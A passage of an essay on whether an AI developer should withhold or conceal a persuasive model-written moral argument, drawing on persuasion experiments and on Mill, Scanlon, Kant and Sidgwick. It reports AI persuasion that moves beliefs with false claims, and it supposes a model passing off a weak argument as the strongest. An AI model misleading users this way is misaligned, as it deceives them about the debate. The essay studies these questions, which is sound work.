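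A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all moved beliefs substantially in both directions. Claude raised belief in the theories by 23 points and lowered it by 17, while Gemini did better arguing against them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Other researchers have found the same weakness with plain questions of fact. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people answered general questions and then discussed some of them with an assistant that argued for a true or a false answer. On the last question, which they had started out unsure about, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after about a minute of conversation, while their accuracy went from 50% to 47%. False answers persuaded them at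 least as well as true ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether the listener felt lied to.

True arguments had other advantages over false ones. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory shifted their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for a theory changed what people would post much less, even when it had changed what they privately believed. The posts were hypothetical, but the results suggest that a false argument may convince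 more people than will share it.

Finally, corrections worked. Before leaving, everyone who had heard a case for a conspiracy theory had a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims from the first. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19 points and ended up about 6 points lower than at the start. This is the best evidence in these studies for releasing an argument together with its refutation. But the correcting model had the full transcript, the original instructions, and particular false claims to rebut. The developer with the 3,000-word argument has nothing to put in a correction, because its ten specialists can't find a flaw. Also, because the researchers were obliged to correct participants immediately, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

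### A fixed text or a live conversation

Most of these results come from conversations, but a developer may be deciding whether to publish a fixed text. In the *Science* experiments, some participants read a 200-word message by a model instead of talking to it. According to Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more than that. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The message alone therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

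Two other experiments found even less benefit from conversation. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), believers in conspiracy theories either talked with an AI or read one message that answered their own stated reasons, and the message worked about as well. Making the AI argue without facts or evidence weakened the effect substantially, but telling people beforehand that it would try to change their minds did not. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 American adults who had never been screened. A single AI message and a chatbot each raised people's stated intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, compared with 7.5 for leaflets written by experts. The trial detected no difference between the two AI versions.

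The single messages in those two experiments were tailored to each reader, which a published text can't be. The 6 or 7 points from the *Science* study are probably a better guide to the effect of a published essay, though a text fifteen times as long, on a moral question, might be much more or much less persuasive. A developer still can't treat a text as harmless just because readers can't converse with it. But publishing a text isn't equivalent to releasing the model that wrote it, since the model could also reply to each reader's objections.

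### From opinions to actions

An opinion recorded in a survey does no harm by itself, so it matters whether people who change their opinions also behave differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. A conversation with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

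The models and prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05, and eight strategies in the second experiment gave a similar result. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best of the eight at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. Helping people plan the action, or asking for a small commitment before a larger one, got more signatures.

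Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while most signatures came from people who already supported it but hadn't acted on it. If dangerous arguments work the same way, a test that counts converts would miss the readers who matter most, because people who already agreed with the conclusion move the slider little or not at all.

AI persuasion also increased charitable donations. In the last of the experiments with human experts, a model competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the model increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the model's group nor the canvassers' group gave detectably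 more than the control group.

Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is easy, legal and socially approved, and a violent act is none of these. A model that gets 20 more people in 100 to sign something may therefore be unable to get even one in a million to hurt somebody, but the possibility can't be ruled out, because average effects reveal very little about the rare reader who acts. If one reader in 100,000 turned violent, even a sample as large as the one in the *Science* study would have about a 46% chance of containing no such person, and a questionnaire at the end of the session would probably miss what anyone did a month later. The volunteers also sign up for paid surveys and pass attention checks, so the sample may leave out some of the lonely or disturbed readers a developer has most reason to worry about.

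## Does withholding an argument wrong the people who would have heard it?

A developer that withholds a persuasive text keeps it from everyone, including the great majority who would have read it without hurting anyone. They lose something if the argument is good, but people often lose things without being wronged. A shop that doesn't stock a book deprives its customers of it, but a customer who felt wronged would have to explain why the shop owed them the book. A defender of openness therefore has to show both that the argument is valuable to readers and that the developer owes it to them.

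### Mill's grounds

The best-known case for the value of hearing unwelcome arguments is in the second chapter of Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859. Mill discusses what happens when a government or public opinion silences someone, and he thinks the main victims are the people who would have listened. Suppression amounts to "robbing the human race", and those who disagree with the opinion lose even more than those who hold it. His reasons depend on what the silenced opinion turns out to be:

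- It may be true. The people suppressing it are sure that it's false, but every age has been sure of things that later ages found absurd. By refusing to let others hear it, they treat their own certainty as if it were absolute.
- It may be partly true, which Mill thought was the commonest case. The prevailing opinion is rarely the whole truth, and the people who supply the missing part usually exaggerate it. In his example, Rousseau was further from the truth than the eighteenth-century admirers of civilisation he attacked, but he saw some things that they had missed.
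- It may be false. Even then, people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them, and eventually forget what the beliefs mean. (Mill counts these as separate losses, so his own list has four grounds.)

The moral restraint that the invented 3,000-word argument opposes may be mistaken, it may have an exception that nobody has noticed, or it may be entirely correct even though its supporters can't say why.

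Mill called it "idle sentimentality" to suppose that truth has a natural power to survive persecution, and he thought that 99 people in 100 are incapable of judging any question that isn't self-evident. He relied on people's ability to correct their mistakes over time, provided that criticism reaches them. The experiments in which false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones are therefore less of a problem for Mill than for someone who expects the better argument to win in a ten-minute conversation. Mill also conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme. He expected calmer bystanders to benefit, and did not claim that open debate would improve the rare reader a developer worries about most.

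### Withholding an argument because it is dangerous

A developer may reply that it is withholding the argument only because it is dangerous, without judging whether it is false. But Mill argued that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", and someone who judges an argument harmful can be as wrong as someone who judges it false. The two judgements are also hard to separate, because whether people would be better off believing something depends partly on whether it is true. Mill chose to test his view on belief in God and commonly accepted moral doctrines, where he thought the case against free discussion looked strongest, so he meant it to cover arguments against moral restraints.

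Mill also considered the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, and nobody requires them to be infallible. He replied that acting on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it.

This reply works better against a censor who is certain than against a developer who has doubts. A developer can admit that the text may be sound and that its own estimate of the danger may be wrong, and still think the risk of publishing is too high. People who leave a building because they think they smell gas aren't claiming to be infallible either. But they can call someone to check the pipes, whereas a developer that keeps the text to itself makes it harder for anyone to discover whether it was wrong.

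The developer in the invented case consulted ten specialists, an arrangement similar to one Mill discusses. The Catholic Church let trusted clergy read heretical books so that they could answer them, but lay people needed special permission, which was hard to get. Mill objected that nobody can know whether an answer is satisfactory unless the people who raised the objection can reply. He added that it was practically impossible to let educated people read something and keep it from everyone else. That may have been true of printed books, but a company can keep a file from the public for a long time. His first objection still holds, because ten readers chosen by the developer are a poor substitute for everyone who might have something to add.

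### The corn-dealer's house

Mill did set a limit at the start of his third chapter. He thought newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor. But the authorities may justly punish someone who expresses the same opinion to an excited mob in front of a corn-dealer's house, or hands it round that mob on a placard, because there it directly instigates a harmful act.

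By this standard, Mill would protect a published essay from moral restraint. Some conversations with a model are more like the speech to the mob. If a user tells a chatbot that he is sitting outside his former employer's house with a gun, and asks for the best argument that he is morally permitted to use it, refusing him would not violate anything Mill defended. But most people who ask about the ethics of violence are not in that position, so Mill's limit supports refusing particular requests much more than withholding an essay from everybody.

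### Scanlon's principle

In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a more exact rule, which he called the Millian Principle. According to the wording in MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, certain harms would not occur without acts of expression, yet they "cannot be taken as part of a justification for legal restrictions". Scanlon listed two kinds:

- harm to people that consists in their coming to have false beliefs as a result of the expression;
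- the harmful consequences of what people do as a result of the expression, where the only connection is that it led them to believe these acts were worth performing, or made them more inclined to believe it.

The word "only" in the second clause separates arguments from recipes. Scanlon gives the example of an inventor's recipe for nerve gas, which a state may restrict because it gives people the means to kill as well as a belief. But if the 3,000 words led 500 people to violence purely by convincing them, a legislature could not count their victims as a reason to ban the text, however many there were.

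Scanlon defended this strict rule by asking how much authority autonomous people could give a state. Autonomous people, in his sense, decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They can accept that the state may punish them for what they do, but they can't let it protect them from false beliefs by choosing which arguments they hear, because they would then no longer be deciding for themselves.

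### Scanlon's second thoughts

Scanlon gave up this defence within a few years. His 1979 article *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* treats the right to free expression as a way of protecting several interests. *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (Scanlon 2011) restates them. Participants have an interest in being able to express themselves and influence others. Audiences have an interest in access to information and opinion. Third parties have an interest in living in a society with healthy politics and a lively culture, even if they neither speak nor listen.

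In the same essay Scanlon calls his earlier appeal to autonomy a mistake because it is "implausibly broad". If the law always had to treat listeners as responsible for their own beliefs, it could never ban false advertising on the ground that customers would believe it. On his later view, a government may ban false advertising if the ban doesn't threaten the interests that free expression protects. It may not ban political speech for being misleading, because that power would clearly threaten people's important interest in making up their own minds about politics. He still accepts that the state may not restrict public discourse to prevent false beliefs, but he no longer derives this from a general requirement to respect autonomy.

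Godfrey-Smith (2026) draws on Scanlon's 1972 argument to defend wide tolerance for expression, while noting that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, however, Scanlon still considers autonomy theories better than their main rivals, which base free speech on democracy.

The later view is less absolute and harder for a developer to apply. Applying it requires asking how important the subject is to the audience, and what would probably happen if a particular body had the power to withhold arguments about it. The subject of the invented text is very important by Scanlon's standards, because he thinks free speech protects people's interest in shaping their society's informal morals and in deciding how to live, as well as discussion of laws and elections. It is much less clear what would happen if developers had this power.

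### Strauss on persuasion and lying

Strauss (1991), in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression*, gave the name "persuasion principle" to a rule he found throughout American free speech law. According to Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech*, the principle is that the government may not restrict speech for fear that it will persuade people to do something harmful, hateful or even illegal.

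Strauss connects this principle to autonomy by comparing suppression with lying. A liar gets people to do what he wants by interfering with the material they reason from. A government that suppresses an argument because people would find it convincing interferes in a similar way, though it removes material instead of adding falsehoods. On this account, the motive matters a great deal. A developer that withholds a text because it is dull is doing nothing like lying, but one that withholds the same text because readers would be convinced and act on it is trying to control what they do by controlling what they know.

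The comparison with lying is weaker for a developer than for a government, though. A lie leaves the person who believes it with worse information than before. A government ban also leaves people worse off, because it takes away something a willing speaker would have told them. A developer that withholds an argument leaves readers with everything they already had.

Strauss thought the principle gives way when the consequences of following it are too severe. He also admitted that it has a libertarian bias, because it concerns only wrongs done by the government and gives too little weight to comparable wrongs by private parties.

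### Does any of this apply to a company?

Scanlon and Strauss were both writing about governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* explains that some philosophers treat free speech as a constraint on what the state may do, and that Scanlon's 1972 principle forbids certain laws without giving anyone a right to speak. A company makes no laws, so neither principle, taken literally, applies to it.

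The reasons behind the principles may still apply to an AI developer. Mill was as worried about social pressure as about law, and thought employers who refuse work to dissenters can silence them as effectively as prison can. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to government restrictions on foreign propaganda because they fail to respect the dignity and autonomy of the people who would have read it, and argues that the same values matter when the censor is not a government. Scanlon's 1979 article also begins by describing rights as limits on what individuals or the state may do.

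His 2011 essay also describes how to argue for such a right. Someone who claims a right has to show that certain interests are very important, that protecting them requires limits on what some agent may do, and that people have reason to accept the burdens of those limits. Readers' interest in serious moral arguments easily meets the first condition. The second depends on whether readers could get the argument elsewhere, which they couldn't if a few companies owned every model able to write it and all those companies refused to release it.

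Robin McKenna discusses this kind of concentration in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper circulated for comments. McKenna worries that a few powerful actors will come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people use to discuss important moral, political and social issues, because producing persuasive AI takes large resources but spreading its output widely is then fairly easy. McKenna thinks this would be a problem even if AI never became much more persuasive than people, and even if those actors offered only genuine reasons for conclusions they believed.

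McKenna is concerned with companies that flood the market, but a company can also shape the market by leaving arguments out. If millions of people use one model to think through moral questions, and its developer has trained it never to give the best case against a particular restraint, many of them will conclude that there is no good case. The concentration of influence in one company isn't clearly a reason to publish, though, because a company that sent the 3,000 words to 50 million customers would be using the same influence. Readers who can run a capable open-weight model can also look for the argument elsewhere, which weakens their complaint against any single developer.

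The third condition, cost, rules out any duty to publish everything. Models produce far more text than anyone could review, and much of it contains customers' private information. A developer could afford a narrower duty not to refuse serious moral and political arguments merely because they are convincing, but the condition also covers any harm those arguments did.

### Is there a duty to publish?

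A philosopher who locks a brilliant essay in a drawer wrongs nobody, even if she does it because she fears its influence. Making her publish it would seriously interfere with her freedom.

When people recognise a duty to publish, they base it on some additional fact. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, requires researchers to make the results of studies on human beings public. The participants took risks to produce that knowledge, and doctors who see only the favourable trials will treat patients badly. If this reasoning extends to AI companies, it applies more clearly to the results of a persuasion experiment than to the argument the experiment tested.

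A stronger case for a duty to publish the argument itself depends on the developer being the only one who has it. If only one person knows that a bridge has collapsed, and can easily and safely warn approaching drivers, that person does wrong by staying silent. The drivers are owed a warning even without a contract or promise. Similarly, if people are about to make an important decision and only the developer has an argument that would change it, the developer seems to wrong them by withholding it.

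The invented case differs from the bridge in two ways. The person at the bridge knows that the warning is true, while the developer has only an argument that its specialists can't refute. Warning the drivers also endangers nobody, while the developer fears that publishing the argument would endanger people. The duty is therefore strongest if the argument is clearly sound, safe to release and unavailable elsewhere, but a developer would have little reason to withhold such an argument.

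Some people might add that companies owe the public access because they trained their models on the public's writing. This argument may support a claim to payment or to affordable use of the models. It is weaker support for a claim to see a particular text, since a novelist who learned to write from library books doesn't owe the library every draft.

Users have a better claim when they ask a direct question. Suppose someone asks a model for the strongest case against the restraint, and it deliberately gives a weak one and presents it as the strongest. The developer has then misled that user about the state of the debate, which is wrong even if nobody has a duty to publish. A plain refusal doesn't mislead the user in this way, and they can still look elsewhere.

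### When the arguer is a machine

A censor who silences a human dissenter wrongs the dissenter as well as the audience. Few people think today's language models have a similar interest in being heard. If they don't, the participant interests on Scanlon's list largely disappear, leaving those of audiences and third parties.

Withholding speech can violate the audience's rights whether or not the speaker has any, at least when a government does the withholding. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the United States Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressees and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any. A reader who wants a model's argument is in a similar position, except that the developer is the source of the argument,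 while the post office was only carrying other people's mail.

McKenna would probably reject the claim that there is no speaker. Persuasion is usually defined as an intentional act, and many philosophers doubt that AI systems have intentions. McKenna therefore treats AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio or television, and regards the company or person using it as the persuader. A developer could then claim a speaker's interest in not spreading arguments it disagrees with. In the invented case, nobody at the company was trying to persuade anyone, since the model wrote the text during another task. But if the company published the text knowing its likely effect, it could hardly say that the model alone was responsible.

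Mill's text supports both the view that a machine's argument is as valuable to listeners as a person's and the view that it isn't. He wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those "who actually believe them" and would defend them in earnest. A dissenter who risks a career for an opinion gives listeners some evidence that it deserves attention, but a model that would argue the opposite a minute later does not, so its listeners can judge only the argument itself.

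Mill worried about what would happen once everyone agreed and no dissenters were left. He wanted teachers to find "some contrivance" that would present the difficulties of a question as vividly as an opponent eager to convert the learner. If important truths have no opponents, he wrote, people should imagine them and supply them with the strongest arguments a devil's advocate could invent. A model that can argue powerfully against any accepted opinion is very close to what he described. Training it to refuse whenever that opinion is a moral one would deprive people of strong opposing arguments on the questions where Mill most wanted them.

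### Withholding for the reader's own sake

A developer might say that it withholds a misleading argument to protect readers from error. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this kind of policy epistemic paternalism in a 1991 article of that name. It means controlling what people learn, without their consent, to improve their beliefs.

It is plausible that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. Goldman argued that this doesn't require anyone who controls a channel of communication to pass on everything relevant. His main example was the law of evidence. American judges often keep relevant facts from a jury, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, because jurors would probably give them too much weight. Schools also leave discredited theories out of science lessons. In both cases someone substitutes their own judgement for the audience's, and the audience may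 end up with more accurate beliefs as a result.

In *Epistemic Paternalism: A Defence* (2013), Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people are both biased and overconfident, so they seldom correct their biases even when someone offers them the means. He concludes that others may interfere with their inquiries if the evidence indicates that this will improve the beliefs of everyone affected, and if the benefit doesn't conflict with other reasons, such as moral ones.

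In a 2018 article, Emma Bullock challenges epistemic paternalism by asking why improving people's beliefs would justify interfering with them. If better beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and faces all the usual objections. If they matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that value would be great enough to override a person's wish to inquire freely.

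The jury example also supports developers less than it seems to. Judges exclude evidence under published rules, after hearing from lawyers on both sides who know what the evidence is, and a higher court can review the decision. The defendant has the most at stake, because a juror's mistake could send them to prison. Most people accept the exclusion of evidence for the defendant's sake, and would be much less willing to let a judge decide what jurors may read at home.

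A developer would also need grounds for thinking that its own judgement is better than its readers'. Suppose that a million people read the invented text and, as among the employees, 30% accept its conclusion. If there is a 20% chance that the conclusion is true, the expected results are:

300,000 × 0.2 = 60,000 people who exchange a false belief for a true one

300,000 × 0.8 = 240,000 people who exchange a true belief for a false one

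On these numbers, withholding the text protects people's beliefs on balance, and publication does better only if the chance is above 50%. But the calculation leaves out the other 700,000 readers, who may understand the restraint better after seeing it challenged, and any critic who finds the flaw once the text is public. It also depends entirely on the 20%, which the developer has no good way to estimate if its specialists can't tell whether the argument is sound.

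### Withholding for other people's sake

A developer has a better reason to withhold an argument if it is protecting people whom readers might hurt, rather than the readers themselves. Those people haven't chosen to read the argument and can't protect themselves by reading it more carefully. Mill's objection to paternalism doesn't apply in this case, since he allowed society to control acts that harm others.

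This reason is also less insulting to readers. Many American pharmacies limit how much of certain cold medicines each customer can buy, because some buyers would make methamphetamine from them. The pharmacist isn't accusing every customer of planning to do this. Similarly, a developer can tell a reader that it doesn't doubt their judgement or intentions, but that it can't publish the text for them without also publishing it for the one person in 100,000 who would act on it.

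Scanlon's 1972 principle would stop a government from using this reasoning to justify a ban, because the cold medicine is a means of causing harm while the text causes harm only by convincing people. But his later view doesn't rule out counting such harms in every case, and private people make similar choices without wronging anyone. For example, if a man is furious with his neighbour, a friend who has thought of a clever justification for hitting the neighbour may keep it to himself.

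However, withholding an argument can also harm third parties. In the version of the invented case where the argument is sound, the restraint is mistaken, and people may be suffering because others observe it. Arguments against accepted moral views have sometimes helped people who had no say in the debate. Arguments against slavery did, though many respectable people at the time considered them dangerous. A developer should therefore count the possible harm to third parties from withholding an argument as well as from publishing it.

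If the argument is sound, the developer can't claim to be protecting readers from error, because the text would correct a mistake they already make. It can cite only the harm readers might do if they dropped the restraint in situations the argument doesn't cover, and it has to weigh this against the harm the restraint causes. If the argument is unsound, the developer can claim to be protecting readers from a false belief and other people from harm, and readers have little to complain about beyond losing a useful challenge. If nobody can tell, a serious risk to others may still justify withholding the text. But a developer that says it is protecting readers from a mistake should be able to identify the mistake, and ten specialists have failed to find one.

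## Is it worse to hide that anything is being withheld?

Even if the developer is entitled to withhold the 3,000 words, it still has to decide what to tell everyone else. It can announce that it has an argument it won't publish, say nothing, or deny having such an argument when asked.

If the developer announces that it is withholding an argument, readers lose only the text. They can still ask what the text is about and how the company reached its decision, or try to work out the argument themselves. They lose these options too if the developer says nothing. If it denies withholding anything, it is also lying, and the lie may mislead people about the company and about how strong the case against the restraint is.

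### Deep and shallow secrets

In 1988, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished deep secrets from shallow ones, and *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) applied the distinction to governments. Suppose a woman's boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance. If she knows about the meeting but not what people said there, the discussion is a shallow secret, and she can ask about it or start looking for another job. If she doesn't know about the meeting, it is a deep secret, and vigilance won't help her. Scheppele concluded that deep secrets should be presumed unjust and come closer to fraud when the person they are kept from had a claim to the information, though the presumption has exceptions, such as surprise parties.

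Pozen treats the depth of a government secret as a matter of degree. A secret is shallower if more people, and more varied people, know that it exists, if they know more about it, and if they learn of it early enough to influence the outcome. By this measure the invented text is not a very deep secret, since 200 employees and ten specialists know about it. But the employees share an employer, and probably many opinions about AI, so telling another 50 of them would add little scrutiny.

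Deep secrets may also be more likely to leak. According to Pozen, officials who object to a shallow secret can argue their case to a wide range of people without giving it away, while those who object to a deep one may have no remedy except full publicity. He thinks this may be why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, telephoned the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme of the George W. Bush administration. The developer has 60 employees who found the argument convincing, and some of them may think the public ought to have it. If each of the 200 readers independently had a 1% chance of leaking the text in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

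1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With a 0.1% chance each, the chance of a leak would be about 18%. These rates are invented, but they show that a developer can trust nearly all of its staff and still expect a leak. If that happened, the public would discover the argument and the concealment at the same time.

### When silence deceives

Thomas Carson holds that silence can deceive people who clearly expect to be told something, and a company can create that expectation without making a promise. Some internet companies regularly state that they have received no secret government orders and remove the statement if they receive one, so that readers can infer the order from its absence. Similarly, if an AI developer has spent three years reporting every alarming text its models produced and leaves one out in the fourth, readers will conclude that there was nothing to report. A safety report that describes six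 reassuring persuasion tests but omits the staff's reactions to the 3,000 words would mislead readers in the same way.

If somebody asks directly, the developer can avoid lying by refusing to confirm or deny that it has such a text. American agencies sometimes respond this way to requests for documents when admitting that a document exists would reveal what they are protecting. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA sent to raise a Soviet submarine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) defends the practice, provided that the public can discuss the permitted grounds for it and there are checks on its use. But the developer has to give the same response even when it has nothing to withhold. If it says "no" in those cases, people can infer from a "no comment" that it has something.

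### Kant's publicity test

In an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the rule on which someone acts, and a rule fails the test if announcing it would defeat its purpose. In one of Kant's examples, a small state lies between two parts of a larger one, which would like to absorb it. The large state can't announce that it absorbs small neighbours that are in its way, because those neighbours would unite against it. Kant took this as a sign that the rule is unjust.

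The test applies to the rule, so the police can pass it without announcing the date of a raid, and a developer can pass it without publishing the text. The three courses give different results:

- "We withhold arguments that we think would cause serious violence, and we say when we have done so." This rule works just as well if everyone knows it.
- "We withhold such arguments, and we never say whether we have any." This one also works if everyone knows it, since people who have read the rule still can't tell whether a text exists.
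- "We withhold such arguments, and we deny having them." Once people know this rule, they stop believing the denials, including the true ones.

Kant's test therefore counts against denying that anything is withheld, but it allows silence under a rule that the developer could state publicly. The test doesn't require the developer to publish the rule, but a company that never does may easily persuade itself that the public would approve of it.

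The result also depends on how the developer words its rule, and Kant didn't say how general the wording should be. A developer could safely announce "we do whatever most reduces serious harm", which might cover the denials as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Luban thought that a rule's failure under publicity indicates injustice only if the rule fails at least partly for morally good reasons. It would therefore be evidence against the rule if the developer couldn't announce it because customers would reasonably object to what was being hidden about the product, but not if the developer couldn't announce it because violent people would rush to find the text.

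Kant meant his publicity test only to detect injustice, so a rule that passes may still be wrong. He recognised that people with overwhelming power have no need to hide their plans. A developer without serious competitors could openly say that it withholds anything embarrassing and still lose few customers.

### Rawls and public rules

The American political philosopher John Rawls made publicity a condition on the principles of justice that govern a society's main institutions. Everyone should know the principles and know that everyone else knows them, so a principle can't rely on people's ignorance to succeed. People should also be able to tell what the principles require and whether others generally follow them. Rawls separately held that citizens should justify political power with reasons that all of them, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably be expected to endorse.

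Rawls's conditions are a useful standard for a company whose decisions affect what millions of people can read, even though a publication policy is not a principle of justice and declining to publish an essay is not an exercise of political power in his sense. Almost anyone could accept preventing violence as a reason for withholding a text. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company withholds only dangerous arguments, because they can't see what it withholds.

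G. A. Cohen, a critic of Rawls, denied that people must be able to verify compliance with a principle of justice. He gave the example of a husband who says his backache prevents him from washing up. Nobody else can measure the pain, but couples should still share housework fairly, and justice requires him to make an honest effort. A developer could likewise ask the public to accept its good faith. But a wife can judge her husband's honesty from years of experience, while the public knows a company largely through what it chooses to publish.

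### Sidgwick and Government House

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness, and some of them think that secrecy can make an action right. Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that society may benefit if nearly everyone keeps a rule and a few people occasionally break it. He thought everyone could openly accept celibacy, because most people would still want to marry. But people's reluctance to lie depends on the belief that lying is wrong, and would fade if they generally came to think it was allowed. Somebody who tells a useful lie may therefore have good reason to hide both the lie and the opinion that it was justified.

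Sidgwick concluded that it may be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what one shouldn't teach others. He added that this doctrine "should itself be kept esoteric", meaning that only a few people should know it. The invented argument could fit his reasoning well, because careful readers might see that the restraint has a few exceptions, while others might extend those exceptions until little of the restraint remained. On Sidgwick's view, it could then be right for the company's staff to know about the argument and for its customers not to.

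But he thought genuine cases were rare, and that if people generally believed secrecy could excuse them, they would be encouraged to hide ordinary wrongdoing, where social disapproval couldn't restrain them. He also thought concealment would usually damage the concealer's own habit of telling the truth.

*Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, defends Sidgwick. It discusses a surgeon who could kill a patient during an operation without arousing suspicion and use the organs to save four others. In a passage quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, they accept that killing the patient would be right, but only if the surgeon can expect perfect secrecy, and they say nobody should recommend it to others. They also accept that there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances, as Brad Hooker notes in his reply, *Publicity in morality*.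 The developer can't expect perfect secrecy when 210 people know about the text, so it can't rely on the boldest part of their defence.

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's doctrine "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. Under this doctrine, an elite knows the real justification for the rules, and everyone else follows them without knowing it. In *The point of view of the universe*, Williams traced this arrangement to a gap between utilitarianism's impartial reasoning and the moral dispositions that make people who they are. For example, people who value honesty for its own sake don't think of it as a way to increase happiness, although that is how utilitarianism justifies it.

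His objection is strongest if the 60 convinced employees stop observing the restraint while the company's model keeps recommending it to everyone else. If they keep observing it, they at least follow the same rule as the public. Even then, the people they are protecting have not had the same chance to examine the case against the restraint.

Defending secrecy in public can also make people doubt the defender's other statements. Singer once argued that people must give all their surplus wealth to the poor, but in a debate with Caplan he asked for roughly 10% of income. Caplan concluded from the 2010 paper that Singer was almost certainly "feigning moderation for the greater good". That is much too confident, because Singer had already argued in print that we ought to advocate a less demanding morality if doing so has better consequences (in a 2002 passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism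 as an esoteric doctrine*). Still, a developer that publicly defended concealment would give people a similar reason to doubt its assurances that its models are safe.

### Deciding openly what to keep secret

In *Secrets* (1982), Bok defines secrecy as intentional concealment and warns that it can damage the judgement of people who keep secrets, because it shuts out criticism that would correct their mistakes. The developer's employees face this risk, since they can't find out how most outsiders would answer the withheld arguments. Bok is especially wary of secrecy combined with power over other people, which a developer has if its models advise millions.

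The political theorist Dennis Thompson asked how a democracy can authorise secrets that its citizens can't inspect. In his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy* (quoted in *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*), he wrote that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values as the reasons against it. For example, citizens may want their government to conceal its negotiating position so that it can carry out the policy they voted for. Thompson's solution was to require democracies to decide openly which secrets officials may keep. The United States does something like this by publishing its rules for classifying documents while keeping the documents secret.

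General rules may still give people very little warning. Pozen discusses the American government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Everyone knew that the government was keeping military secrets, but hardly anyone could have guessed that they included these experiments. A developer's statement that it "may withhold some outputs for safety reasons" is similarly uninformative. To meet Thompson's requirement, the developer should at least say that those outputs may include moral and political arguments, and explain who decides what to withhold and when they will reconsider.

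Even a detailed company policy would lack the democratic authority Thompson had in mind. Customers can stop using a product if they dislike its rules, but they didn't vote on them, and people who never bought the product have even less influence.

### The conflict of interest

A developer may call a text too dangerous to publish when it has other reasons for withholding it. The text might embarrass a company that advertised its model as harmless, frighten customers, attract regulators, or help competitors. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help rivals or make its Gemini models look bad.

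The claim of danger can also work as advertising, since customers may want to pay for a model that writes dangerously persuasive prose. A company might announce that it is withholding text to get publicity, or stay silent to avoid embarrassment, so neither choice proves good faith. A selfish motive doesn't prove that the danger is invented either, because employees who own shares in the company may sincerely believe in a danger even when claiming it benefits them.

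Suppose outsiders think that 20% of the texts a developer withholds are really dangerous. They expect it to give danger as the reason for 90% of those, and for 30% of the texts it withholds for other reasons. When they hear the claim, the chance that the text is dangerous is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If the developer made the claim for only 5% of the texts it withheld for other reasons, the figure would be about 82%. A company's warnings are therefore more informative if it has a record of admitting when it withholds texts out of embarrassment or commercial interest. But outsiders can't calculate the 30% or the 5% if they never see the texts.

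Announcing a secret doesn't solve this problem. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor, points out that governments can use shallow secrets to hide illegal conduct. Company secrets often come out when somebody else makes the same invention or takes a product apart to see how it works. Dreyfuss (2024), in *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets*, argues that some socially important information, including algorithms and training data, never comes out in these ways, and discusses how the law could require companies to disclose it. Nobody outside the company could independently reconstruct the staff's reactions or the specialists' notes either.

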